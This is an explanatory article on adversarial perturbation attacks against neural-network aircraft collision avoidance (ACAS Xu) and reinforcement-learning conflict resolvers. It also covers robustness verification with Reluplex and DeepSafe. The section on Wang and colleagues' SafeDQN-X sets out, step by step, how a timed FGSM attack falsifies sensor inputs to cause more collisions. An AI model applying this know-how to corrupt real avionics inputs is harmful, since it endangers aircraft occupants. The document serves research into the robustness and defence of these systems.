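# Adversarial perturbation attacks on learned aircraft collision avoidance and conflict resolution

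## How aircraft are kept apart and what an adversarial perturbation is

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a neural network's inputs that an attacker chooses to make the network give a wrong output. Researchers first studied these perturbations on image classifiers, but they also matter in aviation because neural networks have become candidates for two tasks that keep aircraft from colliding. Conflict resolution changes an aircraft's heading, speed or altitude minutes ahead, so that aircraft keep the distance the rules require. Collision avoidance is the last resort and acts within about a minute of a possible collision. In both tasks, the network uses the positions, headings and speeds of the aircraft making the decision (the ownship) and the aircraft it must avoid (the intruder). These figures come from sensors and radio broadcasts, so an attacker who can falsify them slightly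 might change the manoeuvre without altering the network.

### The layers that keep aircraft apart

ICAO's *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003), a working paper from the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describes three layers of protection against collisions. Strategic conflict management arranges routes and traffic flows in advance. Separation provision keeps aircraft a prescribed distance apart during the flight, and today air traffic controllers do most of this work. Collision avoidance takes over when separation provision has failed.

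To keep aircraft apart, a controller first looks for conflicts. SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection* (2025), an entry in an online aviation safety reference, gives the official definition of a conflict as a predicted convergence of aircraft in space and time that violates the separation minima. The controller compares projected flight paths, finds a pair that will come too close, and tells one of the crews to turn, climb or change speed.

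Collision avoidance has far less time. Airliners carry a system called ACAS II for this layer. *ACAS Safety Letter* (2022) puts its traffic advisory, which warns the crew to look out for the intruder, at 20 to 48 seconds before the closest point of approach, and its resolution advisory, which tells the crew to manoeuvre vertically, at 15 to 35 seconds before. According to SKYbrary's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, a resolution advisory is meant to produce 300 to 700 feet of vertical spacing, not to restore the separation a controller would require.

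ICAO also asks that collision avoidance, the last layer, be independent of separation provision. It must not depend on components that separation provision uses, because it has to work when those components fail. Nor may anyone count on collision avoidance when calculating whether separation provision is safe enough.

A learned component could go into either of the last two layers. For separation provision, *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) describes tools that would learn from past traffic and advise controllers. *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) instead has a network steer an aircraft through traffic that follows airways under central control. For collision avoidance, the main candidate is a set of networks that would replace the lookup table in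 ACAS Xu, a system for large uncrewed aircraft.

The layer in which a mistake occurs affects how serious it is. If a conflict resolver chooses badly, collision avoidance may still prevent a collision, but no further automatic layer backs up collision avoidance. A false position report that reached both layers would also remove much of the independence that the scheme assumes between them.

### Q-values, policies and the ACAS Xu table

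Both kinds of system use the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential decisions. At each step, the decision-maker takes an action a in state s and receives a reward r, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). In collision avoidance, the state describes the geometry of the encounter, the actions are manoeuvres, and the rewards penalise near collisions and needless alerts.

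The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions from then on, with rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1 for each later step. A policy π is a rule that maps states to actions. One such policy is to choose the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

If designers can write down the probabilities and rewards, a computer can use dynamic programming to compute the Q-values in advance, as the designers of ACAS Xu did. Dynamic programming calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. If the probabilities are unknown or there are too many states, a program can instead learn by trial and error in a simulator. Razzaghi and colleagues describe how, after each step, the program moves its estimate of Q(s, a) a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward it just received plus the discounted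 value of the best next action. When a neural network represents the estimates or the policy, the method is called deep reinforcement learning (DRL). Most learned conflict resolvers are trained with DRL, including the one Wang and colleagues built.

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the ACAS Xu table for horizontal manoeuvres. Seven variables define an encounter:

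- ρ, the distance from ownship to intruder
- θ, the angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's heading
- v_own, the ownship's speed
- v_int, the intruder's speed
- τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation
- a_prev, the previous advisory

A grid over these variables has 120 million points. At each point the table holds a score for each of five advisories, which are clear of conflict, weak left and weak right (turns at 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The table therefore has 600 million numbers and takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after the designers thinned out the original solution by a factor of 180. Julian and colleagues estimated that older avionics computers could accept less than 120 megabytes. Memory has remained an obstacle. In *On the Applicability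 of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) put the memory of the latest variants of GE Aerospace's flight management computer at 512 megabytes.

### Forty-five networks that imitate the table

To shrink the table, Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce it. They fed the network the grid points and adjusted its weights until its five outputs came close to the five stored scores. In many states the best and second-best advisories score almost the same, so a slight error can change the advisory, and an attacker exploits the same narrow margins. To reduce such changes, the researchers penalised an error more heavily when the network scored the best advisory too low or one of the others too high. The network then kept the table's turning advisories in 90 to 94% of states, compared with 72 to 74% under an ordinary squared-error penalty. Over the whole grid,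 with no attacker present, it disagreed with the table in about 2% of states.

The single large network was about fifty times slower than a table lookup, too slow for a system that may have to handle thirty intruders and produce an advisory every second. The researchers therefore split the data by the nine grid values of τ and the five possible previous advisories, and trained one small network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the five remaining inputs, ρ, θ, ψ, v_own and v_int, and gives five scores. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which describes software for proving properties of an early set of these networks, reports six hidden layers and 300 units per network, with the whole set under 3 megabytes. The "ACAS Xu networks" in the attack literature are this research prototype, not the standardised system, which had no approval for European airspace when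 EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) appeared.

In 10 million simulated encounters with random sensor noise, the final networks of Julian and colleagues did about as well as the table. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) is a pass closer than a set distance, which varies between studies. The probability of an NMAC was 1.45 in 10,000 for the networks and 1.47 in 10,000 for the table. The networks reversed the direction of a turn in 3.1% of encounters, compared with 2.7% for the table. As the arithmetic below shows, a good result under random noise gives little assurance of safety against errors chosen by an adversary.

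These networks are copies of a table and were not trained by reinforcement learning. This makes them easier to study, because the table gives the advisory that the network should have given for any grid state. A DRL conflict resolver has no such reference. Researchers who attack one commonly treat the policy's own choice on the true state as correct, and they have to measure the harm in lost reward or in collisions.

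Julian and colleagues treat the highest score as the best, while Katz and colleagues use the opposite sign, so the lowest is best. The two conventions are equivalent. A more important difference is that the networks are only part of the ACAS Xu system. In the full system, a filter turns the sensor readings into a weighted set of possible states, and the system picks the advisory with the best weighted score. An experiment that feeds a single state into a single network leaves this step out. Averaging over nearby states might well weaken a perturbation that only just changes the advisory, though it would do little against a false reading that shifted the whole set.

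### Acting on a false observation

The perturbation problem takes three lines. Let s be the true state and δ the attacker's change to it:

observation: o = s + δ, where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every input i

action: a = π(s + δ)

next state: s′ drawn from p(· | s, a)

The perturbation bound ε is the most by which the attacker may shift any one input. The attack is dangerous because the policy chooses an action that suits the observation o (second line), but both aircraft then move from their actual state s (third line). If a false reading misplaces the intruder, the policy responds to the wrong position.

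Whether a given ε is small depends on the units. Julian and colleagues rescaled the inputs so that each spans a range of 1. If the angle θ covers the full circle, an ε of 0.025 on that scale is 9 degrees, which a pilot or a second sensor might notice. Some studies instead give the bound in physical units, as metres or metres per second, and write it κ.

The definition does not mention neural networks, and the original table can be attacked in the same way, since a false observation would make it return the right advisory for the wrong state. The "Safety Nets" of Christensen and colleagues pair a network with a small table that stores every grid point at which the network errs, so that the combination is correct on the whole grid. This removes the network's own mistakes but does not protect against a false observation. Any policy that chooses among distinct actions has boundaries between them,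 and close to a boundary a tiny δ can change the action. A network can add boundaries where the table has none. Katz and colleagues found one such case, an input on which a network's advisory was inconsistent with the table.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the problem its general form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. They add to the ordinary MDP a set B(s) of allowed false observations for each state, and an adversary ν that picks one of them, ν(s), for the policy to act on. With the bound above, B(s) is the box of all points within ε of s on every input. The strongest adversary against a fixed policy is the one that makes the expected total reward as low as possible. Its effect satisfies an equation much like the one behind dynamic programming, with a minimum over false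 observations in it:

V(s) = min over o in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | o) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

The observation o appears only in the policy, while the transition and the reward depend on the true state s. Models of partial observation cannot express this minimum because their readings are random given the true state.

An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that is deterministic, meaning it takes one fixed action in each state. This is not always true when an adversary can alter the observations. Zhang and colleagues built a three-state example in which the policy that is optimal without an adversary gets no reward once the adversary swaps the observations, while a random policy still gets some. They also proved that, unlike in an ordinary MDP, sometimes no policy is best in every state, so a designer has to trade safety in one situation against safety in another.

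The loss in value from an attack is provably at most a constant times the largest change in action probabilities that any allowed false observation can cause. This limit is useful for a policy whose probabilities vary smoothly, and it led to a training method that penalises such changes. For a policy that always takes the top-scoring advisory, as the ACAS Xu networks do, the limit is of no use near a boundary between advisories, because the probability of an advisory jumps from 0 to 1 there. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) continued this work with a method that alternately trains the policy and a learned adversary.

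### How an attacker finds the perturbation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the standard quick method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs a loss J, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct answer. The attacker computes the gradient of J with respect to the inputs, keeps only the sign of each component, and moves every input by the full allowance in that direction:

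δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

An invented example shows why this works. Suppose a policy chooses between a left turn and a right turn from three scaled inputs x, and the value of left minus the value of right is w·x with w = (0.8, −0.5, 0.3). At x = (0.10, 0.20, 0.20) the difference is 0.08 − 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.04, so the policy turns left. To reverse the choice, the attacker lowers the first input, raises the second and lowers the third, each by ε. Each change reduces the difference, and the total reduction is ε(0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 1.6ε. The choice flips when ε exceeds 0.04/1.6 = 0.025. With ε = 0.03 the policy receives (0.07, 0.23, 0.17), the difference becomes −0.008, and the aircraft turns right.

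Random errors of the same size rarely flip the choice. If each input shifts by exactly 0.03 up or down, only one of the eight combinations flips it. If the errors are spread evenly between −0.03 and 0.03, about one draw in 300 does. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with random noise, and it still misclassified 86 to 90% of FGSM images, depending on the kind of noise. Training on FGSM images lowered that rate to 17.9%.

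Results from images may not carry over to aircraft, because the total shift in the output is ε times the sum of the weights' sizes and so grows with the number of inputs. Tiny changes add up across the hundreds or thousands of inputs in an image, but an ACAS Xu network has only five. An attacker there needs a larger ε, a steeper network or a state in which the margin is already small.

For a linear function such as w·x, FGSM finds the worst point in the box exactly. A neural network is not linear, although the common type with rectified linear units (which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise) consists of many linear pieces joined together. If the box spans several pieces, the gradient at the centre may point the wrong way further out. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues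 (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π(xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xᵏ)))

where α is the step size and Π moves any input that has left the box back to its edge. In tests on image classifiers they started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and for each image the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. From this they conjectured that attackers who use only gradients will not do much better. A rare, worse point could still exist, so an attack that fails does not prove a network safe. The software of Katz and colleagues can supply such a proof for a given state and bound, by showing that no point in the box changes the advisory.

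*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to use these methods against trained DRL policies as they ran. A policy has no labelled correct answer, so the researchers assumed its preferred action was correct and computed the loss from that. For networks that output Q-values, choosing the highest value gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so they converted the Q-values into probabilities to get a usable gradient. They attacked policies for four Atari games, trained with three algorithms, by altering the screen images. In many cases a change of 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 cut the score by half or more.

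### What the attacker knows, and when a wrong choice becomes a collision

FGSM and PGD as described require a white-box attacker, one who has the network's structure and weights. A black-box attacker lacks these but can train a substitute policy on the same task, compute perturbations against it, and apply them to the target. Huang and colleagues found that such perturbations often transfer. They did less damage when the attacker did not know the target's initial random weights, and less still when the attacker did not know the training algorithm, but scores still fell markedly in most games. Training a substitute requires access to a similar training environment, which is easy to get for a game but perhaps not for an avionics product.

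Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that attacking a policy differs from attacking a classifier because each action alters what comes next. An attacker can choose when to attack and can also plan ahead. In their "enchanting attack", a model predicted future game screens, and a planner used the predictions to find a sequence of actions leading to a state of the attacker's choosing. The attacker perturbed the observation to induce the first action, watched what happened, and planned again. The agents ended up in the chosen state more than 70% of the time.

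A single-decision test takes one state and checks whether any δ within the bound changes the advisory. A closed-loop test runs the whole encounter, with each advisory changing the geometry that the network receives a second later, and checks whether the aircraft come too close. Single-decision tests can exaggerate the danger. A strong turn in the wrong direction for one second changes the heading by at most 3 degrees, and if the next reading is accurate, the network can correct the course. Some changed advisories are also harmless because either turn would have cleared the intruder.

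It can also understate the danger. The previous advisory determines which of the 45 networks chooses the next one a second later, and Katz and colleagues observed that the networks were strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. A wrong "strong left" may therefore continue after the false reading that caused it has ended.

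## Attacking a learned controller for one free-flying aircraft

Wang and colleagues describe their 2022 study as the first to examine how vulnerable DRL air traffic controllers are to adversarial perturbations. Their controller steers a single aircraft in free flight, where it chooses its own route instead of following instructions from the ground. They tested it in closed loop, so the results include simulated collisions.

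### The simulated airspace

The simulation is two-dimensional. Between 3 and 25 fixed routes cross the airspace, and each carries one aircraft at a constant heading and speed. The ownship enters from one of the four corners and must reach a randomly placed target. The other aircraft never react to the ownship, so it must do all the avoiding, and no collision avoidance system backs it up. A run ends when the ownship reaches the target or collides, or after 1,000 steps.

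At every step the controller receives 20 numbers:

- the position (x, y) and the two velocity components of each of the three nearest aircraft (12 numbers)
- the ownship's position, velocity components, speed and heading (6 numbers)
- the position of the target (2 numbers)

It then picks one of nine actions, each combining a speed command (accelerate, hold or decelerate) with a heading command (left, hold or right). The reward is +1 for reaching the target, −1 for a collision, −0.5 for a conflict and −0.0001 for any other step. A conflict here is an actual loss of separation, not a predicted one. Step penalties add up to only about 0.1 over a full 1,000-step flight, so a long detour lowers the total reward far less than a single conflict does. Wang and colleagues count an NMAC as a collision but do not give the distance that defines an NMAC.

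### Separate values for safety and progress

A standard deep Q-network (DQN) estimates one Q-value for each action. A low value may reflect a risk of collision or merely a slow route, and the number alone does not distinguish them. SafeDQN-X, the controller that Wang and colleagues designed, uses two networks that receive the same 20 inputs. The goal network learns from the arrival reward and the step penalty, while the safety network learns from the penalties for conflicts and collisions. Because expected rewards add, the two estimates sum to the ordinary Q-value:

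Q(s, a) = Q_goal(s, a) + Q_safe(s, a)

The controller takes the action with the highest sum among those whose safety value is at least the average over all nine. In one published example, another aircraft was close by. The goal network scored "accelerate and turn left" highest because it was the quickest way to the target, while the safety network scored a right turn highest. The controller chose to accelerate and hold the current heading.

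The "X" in the name refers to training on a random number of routes with only the three nearest aircraft as input. Wang and colleagues compared SafeDQN-X with three simpler controllers, which lacked the split into two networks, the nearest-three input, or both. With ten routes, 500 random runs and no attacker, the results were:

| Controller | Networks | Aircraft observed | Collisions | Conflict rate | Ran out of steps | Average steps |
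|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | one | all | 15.0% | 5.52% | 0.0% | 203 |
| SafeDQN | two | all | 11.8% | 1.71% | 3.8% | 325 |
| DQN-X | one | nearest three | 11.8% | 3.69% | 0.0% | 217 |
| SafeDQN-X | two | nearest three | 2.0% | 1.02% | 1.8% | 316 |

SafeDQN-X is clearly the safest of the four, but its flights are about 50% longer than the plain DQN's. The two changes seem to work best together. With only five routes, SafeDQN-X collided in 0.6% of runs, while DQN-X collided in 7.0%, more often than the plain DQN (5.2%), so restricting the input to three aircraft did not help by itself.

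Even so, one collision in fifty flights is a very poor record. Yang and Wei's *Scalable Multi-Agent Computational Guidance with Separation Assurance for Autonomous Urban Air Mobility* reports about one NMAC (a pass within 500 feet) per 10,000 flight hours for a planner that searches ahead through possible manoeuvres. Their aircraft coordinate with one another, which makes the task easier, and the simulators differ in other ways. The gap is still wide enough to show that SafeDQN-X was a proof of concept, as its designers say. Even without an attack, it fails fairly often in dense traffic.

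### How the attack works

Splitting the Q-value also lets an attacker choose what to damage. A safety-directed attack uses the gradient of the safety network, and a goal-directed attack uses the gradient of the goal network. Both are white-box attacks. At each step, the safety-directed version proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker computes the nine safety values for the true observation and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives action a the share exp(Q_safe(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q_safe(s, a′)).
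2. The attacker subtracts the smallest probability from the largest. The difference is the preference score p.
3. If p is below a threshold β, the attacker does nothing and the controller receives the true observation.
4. If p exceeds β, the attacker treats the action with the highest safety value as correct and takes as the loss the negative logarithm of its probability. FGSM then turns this loss into a false observation, with all 20 inputs changed.
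5. Both networks receive the false observation, and the controller chooses an action from it.

The timing rule comes from Lin and colleagues, who devised it for video games under the name "strategically timed attack". It rests on the idea that a wrong action matters most when the values of the actions differ most. Suppose all nine safety values are equal, as they nearly are when no other aircraft is close. Every probability is then 1/9 and p is 0, so the attacker waits. Now suppose one manoeuvre has a safety value of 0 and the other eight have −0.5. The probabilities become 0.17 for the safe manoeuvre and 0.10 for each of the others, p is about 0.07, and an attacker with β = 0.05 strikes. (These numbers are invented.)

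The score is a rough guide because it compares only the best and worst actions. If eight manoeuvres had a value of 0 and one had −1, p would be about 0.08 and the attacker would strike again. But the loss in step 4 only pushes the controller away from its safest action, not towards the most dangerous one, so it would probably switch to another safe manoeuvre. An attacker who aimed for the worst action, or who measured how many actions were dangerous, could probably do the same harm with fewer false observations than Wang and colleagues needed.

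### Collisions under attack

Wang and colleagues ran the attacks with ten routes. They first attacked SafeDQN and SafeDQN-X at every step while varying ε. Safety-directed attacks raised collision and conflict rates but barely changed flight length. Goal-directed attacks made flights much longer and made more of them run out of steps, and they also raised collisions and conflicts significantly.

The next test used a fixed ε of 0.03 and attacked at random steps. Random timing was inefficient. Goal-directed attacks, for example, had to hit more than half of all steps before flights became noticeably longer. When the attacker used the preference score to choose the steps, safety-directed attacks on a quarter of them produced as many collisions as attacks on every step. For the other three measures (conflicts, average steps and flights that ran out of steps), attacking a tenth of the steps was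 enough. On a flight of 316 steps, the average for SafeDQN-X without an attacker, a quarter is about 79 false observations and a tenth is about 32.

Good timing helps most clearly when the attack targets safety. In the caption to their comparison, Wang and colleagues call the timed attack better than the random one for safety but "the same" for the goal, which may mean only that the timed attack matched a constant one. They plot the rates under attack as curves without giving numbers in the text. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a quarter of the effort achieves the full effect more strongly than it supports any particular figure for the added risk.

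Wang and colleagues attribute the extra collisions under an attack on the goal network to the extra time in the air. SafeDQN-X collided in 2.0% of flights, which lasted about 316 steps on average. If the risk per step stayed constant, flights that used all 1,000 steps would collide about 6% of the time. Longer flights could therefore at most triple the collision rate, and any larger increase would need another cause.

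One explanation is that both of the controller's networks receive the same false observation, so a perturbation computed from the goal network also corrupts the safety values that are supposed to rule out dangerous actions. Counting collisions per step rather than per flight would have distinguished between the two explanations. In either case, the results do not fully support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that each attack affects only its chosen target, because the goal-directed attack also affected safety, although the safety-directed attack did not affect progress.

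### How large a change of 0.03 is

Wang and colleagues do not state how they scaled the inputs, so readers must infer what an ε of 0.03 means in physical units. They adapted their airspace from an earlier simulator by Yang and Wei. One possible scaling appears in the code for a related simulator, *Multi Agent Autonomous On-Demand Free Flight Operations in Urban Air Mobility*. The code describes each aircraft by the same eight quantities that SafeDQN-X receives about its ownship and target, and it includes a function that rescales them to between 0 and 1 before they enter a neural network.

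If SafeDQN-X used the same scaling, the attacker could change each input by 3% of its range. This is about 11 degrees for a heading that covers the full circle. For a position, it depends on the width of the airspace. In Yang and Wei's later simulator, landing sites are up to 32 km apart, and 3% of that is 960 metres, more than six times the 500 feet that define an NMAC there. The error in relative position could be twice as large along each axis, because the attacker shifts the ownship and the intruders separately. These distances are illustrative, since Wang and colleagues may have used a smaller airspace or a different scaling. But they suggest that the perturbations may have been large compared with the distances that matter for safety, in which case a wrong manoeuvre is unsurprising.

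The attacker in this experiment also has unusual freedom over the inputs. Two of the 20 numbers give the target's position, which the aircraft would normally store on board rather than receive by radio. Six describe the ownship, and two of those (speed and heading) can be calculated from the velocity components. The attack changes all of these numbers independently, so the false speed and heading will usually be inconsistent with the false velocity. Checking for this inconsistency would restrict the attacker to a smaller set of changes, but Wang and colleagues included no such check.

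### Whether a better controller is easier to attack

When Wang and colleagues applied timed attacks to all four controllers, only SafeDQN-X performed markedly worse as the attacks became more frequent. They concluded that the more powerful model is the more vulnerable one. If that held in general, every improvement in ordinary safety would bring a hidden vulnerability to attack.

Their own explanation supports a narrower conclusion, because the attacker uses the values of the controller under attack to decide when to strike. SafeDQN-X has informative safety values, so its preference score identifies the dangerous moments. The other controllers have poorer values, so an attacker who relies on them strikes at poorly chosen moments. The comparison therefore mixes how easily a false observation misleads each controller with how well each controller's values reveal when to attack. Using one schedule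 for all four, such as attacking whenever another aircraft comes within a fixed distance, would have separated the two effects. Constant attacks also remove the effect of timing, but Wang and colleagues report those only for SafeDQN and SafeDQN-X, not for DQN or DQN-X.

The attacks also differed. Those on SafeDQN and SafeDQN-X targeted safety, while those on DQN and DQN-X, which have no separate safety network, targeted overall value. Some of the attacks on overall value may have slowed the aircraft down instead of endangering it.

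Without an attacker, SafeDQN-X collided in 2.0% of flights and the other controllers in 11.8% or more. A rise of several percentage points would be obvious on the SafeDQN-X curve but would still leave it safer than an unattacked DQN. An operator choosing between controllers would care about the collision rate under attack at least as much as about how much the attack raised it.

The attacks affected SafeDQN-X most even though it has only 20 inputs, which favours the conclusion of Wang and colleagues. The gradient sign method normally has a larger effect on a controller with more inputs, and the controllers that observe all the traffic would have 48 on ten routes, if they describe each aircraft by the same four numbers. But the result is just as consistent with badly timed attacks on the other controllers.

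The safety values may also be inaccurate as estimates of the expected total safety reward. Wang and colleagues report a value of 0.1352 for a state with no aircraft nearby and −0.0013 for a dangerous one. The safety reward is never positive, so the true expected total cannot be above zero, and the network overestimated it in the safe state. It did rank the two states correctly, but the attack does not require even that, because adding the same amount to all nine values leaves the preference score unchanged. A controller is easy to attack in this way if it estimates well how much the actions differ in safety. An attacker might get much the same information by watching the traffic, because the choice of manoeuvre matters most when aircraft are close and converging.

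### Whether secrecy would protect the controller

Wang and colleagues conclude from their results that leaking a controller's structure could cause serious safety problems. They recommend that such systems be "transparent to explanation but encapsulated to usage", so that users can see why the controller chose an action but not how it works internally.

Keeping the safety network secret would stop the attack as Wang and colleagues ran it, because the attacker needs the network's gradient. It might not stop an attacker who trained a substitute network, a method Huang and colleagues had tried on Atari games. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on transfer between DRL models, but they did not test how well attacks transfer between conflict resolvers. They could have done so easily by computing perturbations on DQN-X and feeding them to SafeDQN-X, since both take the same 20 inputs.

 

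*Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment of Advanced Air Mobility Systems* (Pieper, 2024) provides more direct evidence, using an attack that needs no access to the victim's workings. In simulations of several cooperating aircraft with learned policies, falsifying the observations of just one aircraft raised the risk of an NMAC at several traffic densities. This shows that hiding a network is not enough in general, but the policies differ from SafeDQN-X, so the result does not show how much secrecy would have protected that controller.

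The two halves of the recommendation also conflict, because the safety values that would explain a manoeuvre to a pilot are the same ones an attacker would use to time the attack. Someone who could feed chosen inputs into a copy of the controller and read those values could estimate the gradient without seeing the weights. They would change one input at a time, which takes 21 queries for 20 inputs. This might be possible with a purchased unit on a test bench, but a cockpit display would not allow it.

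### Defences and later attacks

Wang and colleagues tested no defence, so their results do not show how much of the lost safety a defence could restore. In *Fragility impact of RL based advanced air mobility under gradient attacks*, Panda and Guo (2023) compared a safe DQN with a plain DQN under adversarial attacks and data packet loss, measuring conflicts, collisions and fuel use. They treat the safe design as a way to mitigate attacks, whereas Wang and colleagues found that their own safe design was the most vulnerable of the four they tested.

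Other researchers changed how the controller is trained. Pieper found that a minimax criterion, which optimises a policy for the worst case, made the aircraft more robust to false observations. *Action robust reinforcement learning for air mobility deconfliction against conflict induced spoofing* describes a related approach that gave drones under spoofing attacks more conflict-free paths than existing reinforcement learning methods did. Attacks now also target policies that separate many aircraft at once. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) describes an attack that uses a formula to calculate the perturbation from the gradient of the value function, without training an adversary.

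## Small input changes that alter a single ACAS Xu advisory

The ACAS Xu networks can be tested more exactly than by flying a controller through simulated traffic. Each has only five inputs and 300 hidden units, so software can examine every possible reading within a given distance of the true one and either find a reading that changes the advisory or prove that none exists. Each test covers a single decision, whereas *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems* examines whole encounters with an ACAS Xu network.

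### Proving that an advisory cannot change

Katz and colleagues call a network locally robust at an input, for a given bound, if changing any or all of the input's five values by up to that bound never changes the advisory. Their software, Reluplex, tests this by searching for a counterexample, which is an input within that bound for which another advisory scores at least as well as the original one.

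Most of the search involves only linear relations. The box is a set of upper and lower limits, each layer computes weighted sums, and a comparison of two scores is an inequality. The simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities, can handle all of these but not the hidden units, because each one either passes its input on or outputs zero. Trying both possibilities for all 300 units would mean solving 2³⁰⁰ separate problems.

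Reluplex gives each unit one variable for its input and another for its output. It temporarily allows the two to be inconsistent, then repairs the inconsistencies one by one. It splits the problem into two cases, with the unit active or inactive, only after repairing the same unit five times. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units settled all the others.

If the search finds values that satisfy every constraint, those values include a reading that changes the advisory. If every case ends in a contradiction, the advisory is the same throughout the box.

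Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary input points on one network, using five bounds on the size of the input change. They did not convert the bounds into physical units, so the table below gives conversions. These assume that each input variable is scaled to a range of 1, as in the work of Julian and colleagues. They also assume full ranges of 60,760 feet for distance, a full circle for each angle, 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the ownship's speed and 0 to 1,200 feet per second for the intruder's.

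| Bound | Distance | Each angle | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Inputs where the advisory can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 608 ft | 3.6° | 11 ft/s | 12 ft/s | 0 of 5 |
| 0.025 | 1,519 ft | 9° | 28 ft/s | 30 ft/s | 0 of 5 |
| 0.05 | 3,038 ft | 18° | 55 ft/s | 60 ft/s | 2 of 5 |
| 0.075 | 4,557 ft | 27° | 83 ft/s | 90 ft/s | 2 of 5 |
| 0.1 | 6,076 ft | 36° | 110 ft/s | 120 ft/s | 2 of 5 |

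At three of the five inputs, an attacker could simultaneously misreport the distance by more than a mile and both angles by 36 degrees without changing the advisory. This result gives little idea of how common fragile states are, because it depends on how close the tested inputs lie to a border between two advisories.

Proofs also take longer as the box grows. At one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds for the smallest bound and about four hours for the largest.

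### Regions where the advisory should stay the same

Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *DeepSafe*, looked for whole regions of inputs in which one advisory should apply, rather than picking single inputs. They started from 2,662,704 inputs to one ACAS Xu network, each with a known advisory. According to *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018), the researchers generated these inputs by combining, in every possible way, important values that the networks' developers had supplied for each input variable. They then ran the network on the combinations and verified the advisories.

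Gopinath and colleagues grouped the inputs using k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points into k clusters. They set k to the number of different advisories, then kept splitting clusters that contained more than one advisory until none did. This produced 7,100 clusters of two or more inputs and 146 single inputs. Because the edges of a cluster may lie close to a border between advisories, they reduced each cluster's radius to the average distance of its members from the centre.

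They then ran Reluplex on the 40 densest clusters, with a limit of 12 hours for each. For every rival advisory, it searched the cluster for an input that the network would score as well for that rival as for the expected advisory. The results were:

- 18 clusters were safe against every rival advisory.
- 9 were safe against some rivals, and the solver ran out of time on the others.
- 3 produced no answer for any rival within the time limit.
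- 6 contained counterexamples.

These figures account for 36 of the 40 clusters. The researchers also applied the method to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and found counterexamples in all ten clusters they checked. The ACAS Xu network was harder to mislead, which is consistent with its having far fewer inputs (5 against 784).

The proofs cover less of the input space than the cluster counts suggest. Gopinath and colleagues formed the clusters by straight-line distance, which Reluplex cannot express. It can express the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs, so they used it to check a diamond-shaped region inside each round cluster. In five dimensions, the diamond fills only about 5% of a ball with the same radius.

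By 2018 the method had proved 177 regions safe, 125 of them against a change to any other advisory and 52 against a change to particular ones. Păsăreanu and colleagues give one guarantee in full, for a region centred, in scaled units, at 0.19 for distance, 0.31 for the intruder's bearing, 0.28 for its relative heading and 0.33 for each speed. The advisory stays at "clear of conflict" if the changes to the five inputs add up to no more than 0.28. On the scaling used in the table above, this would allow an error of 17,000 feet in distance alone or 100 degrees in bearing alone. Some parts of the input space are very hard to attack, and the weak points lie near the borders between advisories.

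### Whether a flip at a border matters

Gopinath and colleagues showed their six sets of counterexamples to the networks' developers, who advised that a realistic counterexample should differ only in distance and bearing from nearby inputs that the network handles correctly. The researchers therefore repeated the search with the relative heading and both speeds fixed, first at the centre of each cluster and then at the combination most common in it. Two of the six clusters no longer had counterexamples, but the other four did. In three of the four published examples, the network chose a strong turn in the opposite direction, with "strong left" instead of "strong right" in two and the reverse in the third. In the fourth, it chose "strong right" instead of "clear of conflict".

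The experts confirmed that these counterexamples were valid, but considered them "small-range or border cases" of little interest and called ACAS Xu a fairly robust system.

A small input change that reverses an advisory can be nearly harmless. Suppose an intruder is approaching almost exactly head-on. The ownship can pass it on either side, so the best advisory has to switch from left to right somewhere near a bearing of zero. A tiny bearing error at that switch point will reverse the turn, but either turn works about equally well there.

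The lookup table makes it possible to measure the cost. Let C(s, a) be the table's score for advisory a in the true state s, with low scores best, as in the convention of Katz and colleagues. If a false reading replaces advisory a with a′, the damage is

C(s, a′) − C(s, a)

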